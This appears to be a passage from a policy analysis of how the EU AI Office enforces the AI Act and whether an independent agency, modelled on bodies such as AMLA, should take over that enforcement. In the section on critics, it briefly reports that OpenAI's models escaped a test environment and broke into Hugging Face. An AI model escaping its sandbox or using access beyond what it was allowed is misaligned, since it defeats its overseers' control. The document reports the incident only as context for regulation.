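Eight think tanks have asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item.

The enforcement reported so far consists mainly of questions. On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. His firm represents such providers, so he has seen this supervision first-hand but may also write with their interests in mind. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects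 companies to have their documents ready.

The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser. Uuk reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Critics wanted the Commission to move faster. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. In the autumn, Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also thought the Commission's working methods were wrong for a field that changes so quickly.

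At a conference reported in the same issue of Uuk's newsletter as Voss's remarks, Virkkunen praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with the problem and said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Her response was general and did not answer Voss's complaint about speed.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence against the Office than it seems. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the models had escaped from a test environment, so it was unclear whether the rules applied. An independent agency would have faced the same uncertainty. Voss's remark about working methods is more relevant to the Office's position inside the Commission, but he gave no example of a decision that the Commission's procedures had delayed.

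Member states were running late too. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of the contact point that each should have named by August 2025, according to a parliamentary briefing that 高 cites. National authorities need these contact points to formally ask the AI Office to take up a case.

### What agency researchers recommended

Jarle Trondal, who studied EU agencies with Morten Egeberg, co-wrote the 2024 article by Novelli and colleagues. They compare three designs: a Commission department, an agency, and a hybrid in which a department works alongside one or more agencies. They expect the hybrid to be the most robust, because it balances the strengths and weaknesses of the other two.

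Some of their concerns have since become less pressing. They feared that the Commission's confidentiality rules, which protect companies' commercial interests among other things, would hide the Office's work from the public. The 2026 amendments require the Office to publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and fines involving AI systems, but it doesn't have to publish a decision not to open an investigation.

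Their concern about the Board remains. They want it to be able to correct national decisions, particularly on facial recognition in countries where democracy is weakening. Police use of such tools is still largely a matter for national authorities. They also propose a hub to coordinate the many EU bodies that deal with AI, and a unit to collect good and bad practice from all of them.

They would also merge the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, which seems a mistake. The Panel's experts must be independent of AI providers, whereas the Forum exists partly to represent companies. A merged body would make it harder to tell expert advice from lobbying.

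Their most ambitious recommendation is to turn the Office into an agency like the European Medicines Agency, with its own legal identity and the power to make binding decisions. This would make it more independent of the Commission's political agenda. They admit that the agency could become isolated, or limit its workload by covering only "pure AI" and not products that contain AI. It could also diverge from the Commission's aims. To prevent this, they suggest that the Commission keep a unit that duplicates part of the agency's work, which would make the result similar to their hybrid.

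They are not very worried about drift, because research shows that agencies stay close to their "parent" department in the Commission. But that finding also weakens their case, because an AI agency that stayed close to DG CONNECT would gain less freedom from the Commission's politics than they hope. A unit duplicating the agency's work could reduce that freedom further.

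## Would a separate EU agency enforce the AI Act better?

A separate agency would probably be harder to pressure over individual cases, but there is little evidence on whether it would enforce the AI Act better overall. Some supporters mainly want a centre of expertise, while others want the agency to take over the Commission's power to fine companies.

### The proposals

The idea of a separate EU agency predates the AI Act. Parliament called for a European agency for robotics and AI that would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, according to *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *Foundations for the Future* (2021) described an agency that would investigate AI systems on request or on its own initiative.

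The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital companies, called for a separate agency while the Act was still a draft. Its paper *The case for an EU AI Agency* argues that AI is too complex and changes too quickly for the Board the Commission had planned, and that the cost of compliance could leave Europe dependent on AI made elsewhere. The proposed agency would bring together experts from the member states, train national authorities and help small companies find funding, and could make binding decisions on technical standards and regulatory sandboxes.

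The Alliance argues mostly by analogy, pointing to the European nuclear community Euratom and the cybersecurity agency ENISA as bodies that Europe created in response to new technologies. But Euratom has its own treaty and ENISA mainly coordinates, so neither shows how well an AI enforcer would work. Lawmakers have since given the AI Office some of what the Alliance wanted. The European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives smaller companies priority access to any sandbox the Office sets up.

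Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, asks whether a stronger agency is still needed now that the Office exists. He argues that it could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and help the EU cooperate internationally, and that it would serve the EU's technological sovereignty. These benefits don't necessarily require taking enforcement away from the Commission, and an advisory agency like the European Food Safety Authority might achieve much of what he describes.

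Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen go much further in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026). Zenner writes in a personal capacity, but he runs the office of Axel Voss, the MEP who criticised enforcement of the AI Act. Zenner and Koomen object that the Commission writes digital laws, enforces them, and negotiates trade with the home governments of the companies it polices. They also think enforcement is too fragmented and understaffed. They count 171 digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies with some role in applying them, though most of those roles may have little to do with enforcement. The Commission holds about a third of the 597 mandates they found, but only 18 of its mandates are for enforcement.

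The proposed Digital Enforcement Agency would enforce the AI Act, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. It would also handle some cross-border data cases. The agency would investigate and fine companies, while the Commission would still decide which companies and models face the strictest rules. The plan would start with a forum of existing regulators in 2027 and end with treaty change.

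Zenner and Koomen propose turning HaDEA, an executive agency that runs health and digital spending programmes, into the agency as part of the EU's 2028–2034 budget. An executive agency cannot enforce the law against companies, so the plan needs a founding regulation and amendments to the digital laws, even though Zenner and Koomen advertise it as requiring "no new EU agency". Reusing HaDEA would save some work on offices and recruitment but would not avoid a difficult negotiation.

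Their evidence of political interference comes mainly from the enforcement of other laws. They report that the Commission delayed DMA decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after US tariff threats, and that Ursula von der Leyen personally held up a Google fine in early 2026. Bertuzzi adds in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that the trade commissioner reportedly lobbied to delay a sanction against Google in 2025. But the Commission does not always give way. Euronews, which published the article, also reported an €890 million fine on Google "despite looming new US tariffs".

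Zenner and Koomen also criticise the Irish data protection authority, which campaigners accuse of dismissing 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. This example only weakly supports Zenner and Koomen's case, because EU law already requires the Irish authority to be independent. They accept that independence alone is not enough.

### Why Bruegel would start with platforms

Bruegel's March 2026 paper raises the same concern about conflicting roles but recommends less. It warns that the Commission might go easy on American companies for fear of tariffs, or treat them too harshly because it wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology.

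The first danger is better documented, since the United States openly demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. For the second, Bruegel counted uses of the phrase "protect European" in Commission documents on digital policy, which rose from about four a year between 2000 and 2019 to 48 a year between 2020 and 2025. But the phrase could refer to protecting consumers as easily as companies. Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had enforced the digital laws incorrectly, though it notes that a failure to open a case is hard to detect.

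It then evaluates whether an agency would improve enforcement of each law and whether creating one would be feasible. It argues against an agency for the DMA because the people enforcing that law work closely with the Commission's competition department. Separating them could also lead two authorities to punish a company twice for the same conduct.

Bruegel supports a separate agency for the DSA, which attracts the most political pressure because it affects free speech. Bruegel does not expect the DSA's obligations to change soon, and Commission guidelines increasingly spell out what platforms must do, which leaves the enforcer less to decide. For the AI Act, Bruegel would wait, because the rules are still changing and the Commission needs its enforcement experts to help write them.

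The 2026 amendments, adopted four months later, make this division awkward. If an agency took over only the DSA, it would supervise ChatGPT under that law while the AI Office supervised it under the AI Act. Bruegel's objection to separating the DMA from competition policy would also apply.

### The enforcement game

Bruegel uses a simple game to show how independence could protect enforcement from foreign threats. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose a tariff. Bruegel gives the payoffs only as letters, but suppose, for illustration, that enforcement adds 3 to the EU's payoff and subtracts 2 from the US's, while a trade war subtracts 5 from the EU's and 4 from the US's. The EU's payoff comes first in each cell.

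| | US imposes a tariff | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | −2, −6 | 3, −2 |
| EU does not enforce | −5, −4 | 0, 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing, whether or not the US imposes a tariff. It gets −2 instead of −5 if there is a tariff, and 3 instead of 0 if there isn't. The US does better without a tariff whether or not the EU enforces, so the EU enforces and the US imposes no tariff.

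Now suppose the US convinces the Commission that it will impose a tariff if, and only if, the EU enforces. The Commission then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it drops the case, so it drops the case. The threat works because a trade war would hurt the EU more than enforcement would benefit it. The US gets 0 instead of −2 without having to impose the tariff.

If an agency is bound to enforce the Act, the EU can no longer choose the bottom row of the table, where it doesn't enforce. The US then gets −6 if it imposes a tariff and −2 if it doesn't, so it no longer gains anything from a tariff. Bruegel therefore expects retaliation to be unsustainable in the long run. It gives the example of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, whose investigation of X led the US to threaten Britain. The British government had no power to call off the investigation.

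But the threat deterred the Commission only because the US seemed willing to hurt itself. If the US is just as willing to do so when it faces an agency, the EU gets −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets by giving in. If the probability of a tariff is p, the EU's expected payoff from being bound to enforce is 3 − 5p, which is above 0 only if p is below 60%. Bruegel itself describes the 2025 US tariffs on vehicles from Canada and Mexico as self-defeating, so the risk of retaliation is hard to dismiss.

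The US could threaten the legislators instead. If they can stop enforcement by weakening the law, they will compare the −2 from a trade war with what they would lose politically by changing the law. They will give in if that loss is less than 2. An agency therefore helps only to the extent that changing a law is harder than dropping a case.

Changing the law is usually harder, because it takes a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and the agreement of the Council. Still, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act took only about eight months from proposal to adoption. Two of Bruegel's examples of the Commission yielding to the US also concerned making rules, so an enforcement agency would not have prevented them. The Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021, and in 2024 it removed sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services.

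Politicians could also cut the agency's budget. To make this harder, Zenner and Koomen would fund it partly through fees on the companies it supervises. The DSA already has such a fee, capped at 0.05% of a company's global annual net income, but the AI Act has none for model providers. The European Parliament and Council now let the AI Office recover its supervision costs from providers of AI systems that break the rules. This income isn't steady, and fines go into the general EU budget.

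These routes are slower and more visible than quietly dropping a case, which gives an agency an advantage, though a smaller one than in the game.

### Changing rules and scarce experts

Zenner and Koomen answer the objection that the rules are unstable by saying their agency would start about two years after the relevant AI Act rules took effect. This is roughly right for general-purpose models, but the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The Commission also plans a broad review of digital law in early 2027, which could lead to more changes.

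Bruegel is also concerned that the Commission would write worse AI laws if its experts left for an agency. But Egeberg, Trondal and Vestlund found that agencies had become integral to the Commission departments' policy work, so the experts might still help from outside.

The AI Office's small number of model evaluators is a more serious problem. If the Commission kept enough of them to write rules and designate models, the agency would start with hardly any.

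The Office's new powers strengthen the arguments both for and against a separate agency. The Commission now handles more cases in which politics could interfere, including those about ChatGPT, so independence has become more valuable. But the Office is still learning to use these powers, and moving it now could set enforcement back.

### What Meroni would allow

The Meroni doctrine, as relaxed by the ESMA judgment, allows an agency to use some discretion if the law sets clear limits and courts can review its decisions. Bruegel thinks an AI agency would run less legal risk than one enforcing the DMA, because much of the AI Act concerns technical compliance. But the risk would depend on which powers the agency was given.

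The power to request information is the easiest to delegate, since the law can specify what the agency may ask for and why. Testing models is mainly technical. Deciding which dangerous capabilities to test for takes some judgment, but lawmakers or the Commission could set the criteria.

Designating models that pose systemic risk is harder. The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. An agency could easily apply that threshold. But the Commission can also designate a model based on other information, which gives it wide discretion over who must follow the strictest rules. Zenner and Koomen would leave designation with the Commission, which would be legally safer but would expose the Commission to pressure over models below the threshold.

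The power to judge whether a developer has done enough to reduce a systemic risk is probably the hardest to delegate. No number shows when a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks are good enough. Bruegel says that enforcing the AI Act involves little discretion, but concedes in a footnote that the duties to reduce systemic risk may involve more. Independence could also matter most for these duties. Delegating this power to an agency would be easier to justify if lawmakers or the Commission first wrote more precise standards.

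Letting an agency fine companies is probably acceptable, because the Act caps the fines and the courts can review them. ESMA can already fine companies. Letting an agency order a model off the market would be riskier, since the order could harm every business that relies on the model, and weighing that harm is close to making economic policy.

Bruegel, like Zenner and Koomen, treats the creation of the anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, as confirmation that the EU can delegate such powers. AMLA's creation shows that Parliament and the Council thought so, but only the Court can settle the question. After its Banco Popular ruling, the safest design might be for the Commission to endorse the agency's main decisions, but that would bring back the political pressure the agency is meant to avoid.

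### AMLA as a model

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise 40 complex, cross-border financial groups. Bruegel describes how an agency for platforms could copy AMLA's two boards. The heads of national authorities would sit on a General Board, while a smaller Executive Board would decide on breaches and fines. AMLA's Executive Board has a chair and five independent full-time members. At the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the heads of the national regulators decide on breaches and fines, so they may have to judge companies from their own countries.

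The Commission proposes candidates for AMLA's chair, Parliament scrutinises them and the Council makes the appointment. The Council can remove the chair only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. The head of the AI Office has no such protection. AMLA also charges banks fees based on their size and risk, so it relies less on the EU budget.

AMLA expects to have just over 400 staff, about ten for each group it supervises directly. Zenner and Koomen use the same ratio to estimate that the agency they propose would need 450 to 500 people. About 140 would work on general-purpose models and data processing, roughly as many as the whole AI Office has today. About 350 of the total would come from the Commission's enforcement units, though some of those posts are only planned.

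The estimate is very rough. Only half of AMLA's staff will supervise the 40 groups directly, in joint teams with national officials. Zenner and Koomen count a company once for each field in which the agency would supervise it. And there's no particular reason an AI developer should need as many supervisors as a bank.

Setting up an agency also takes time. Bruegel expects an agency for the DSA to take three to four years. A task force in the Commission's financial services department is recruiting staff and finding premises for AMLA, which was legally created in June 2024 and should be fully operational about four years later. AMLA's design looks promising, but its direct supervision has no track record yet.

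### The reviews due in 2028 and 2029

The AI Act requires the Commission to consider this question. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether amendments could make supervision and governance more effective, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page. Zenner and Koomen note that the Commission must also evaluate by then whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

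Article 112 also requires the Commission to report, by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, on how the Act is enforced and whether the EU needs an agency to fix any shortcomings. If appropriate, the Commission must propose amendments along with the report.

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 112, but they reduced the evidence available for the first review. By August 2028, the main rules for high-risk systems will have applied for only eight months, and those for AI in regulated products will just be starting to apply. The 2029 review will have another year of evidence.

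The Commission has an interest in the review's result, because it will be assessing whether to give up its own powers. Waiting for the review would also mean a long delay. Even an agency created the day the 2029 report was due would not be fully operational until 2033 if it took as long to set up as AMLA. This is why Zenner and Koomen want a proposal ready during the current budget negotiations.

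### Where governments and Parliament stand

Parliament has been more open to EU enforcement agencies than member state governments have. In 2020 it asked the Commission to assess whether a new or existing authority could enforce the future DSA. The liberal and Green groups later supported an agency for that law, and in November 2025 the Socialists reportedly asked for a formal inquiry into how the Commission was enforcing it. These positions concern platforms, so they do not show that today's Parliament would support an agency for AI.

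EU governments are divided over a separate agency. Ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel, and French president Emmanuel Macron accused the Commission of being afraid to take on American technology companies. That December, the Council called for stronger digital governance at EU level. But Zenner and Koomen report that Ireland has defended its role as host to most of the American platforms, and Germany has defended the powers of its federal and state authorities. Bertuzzi adds that governments have been unwilling to pay for a costly new body. The Commission has welcomed new powers for itself but resisted passing them to independent agencies.

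When Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in July 2026, they expanded the AI Office and left the question of an agency to the 2029 review.
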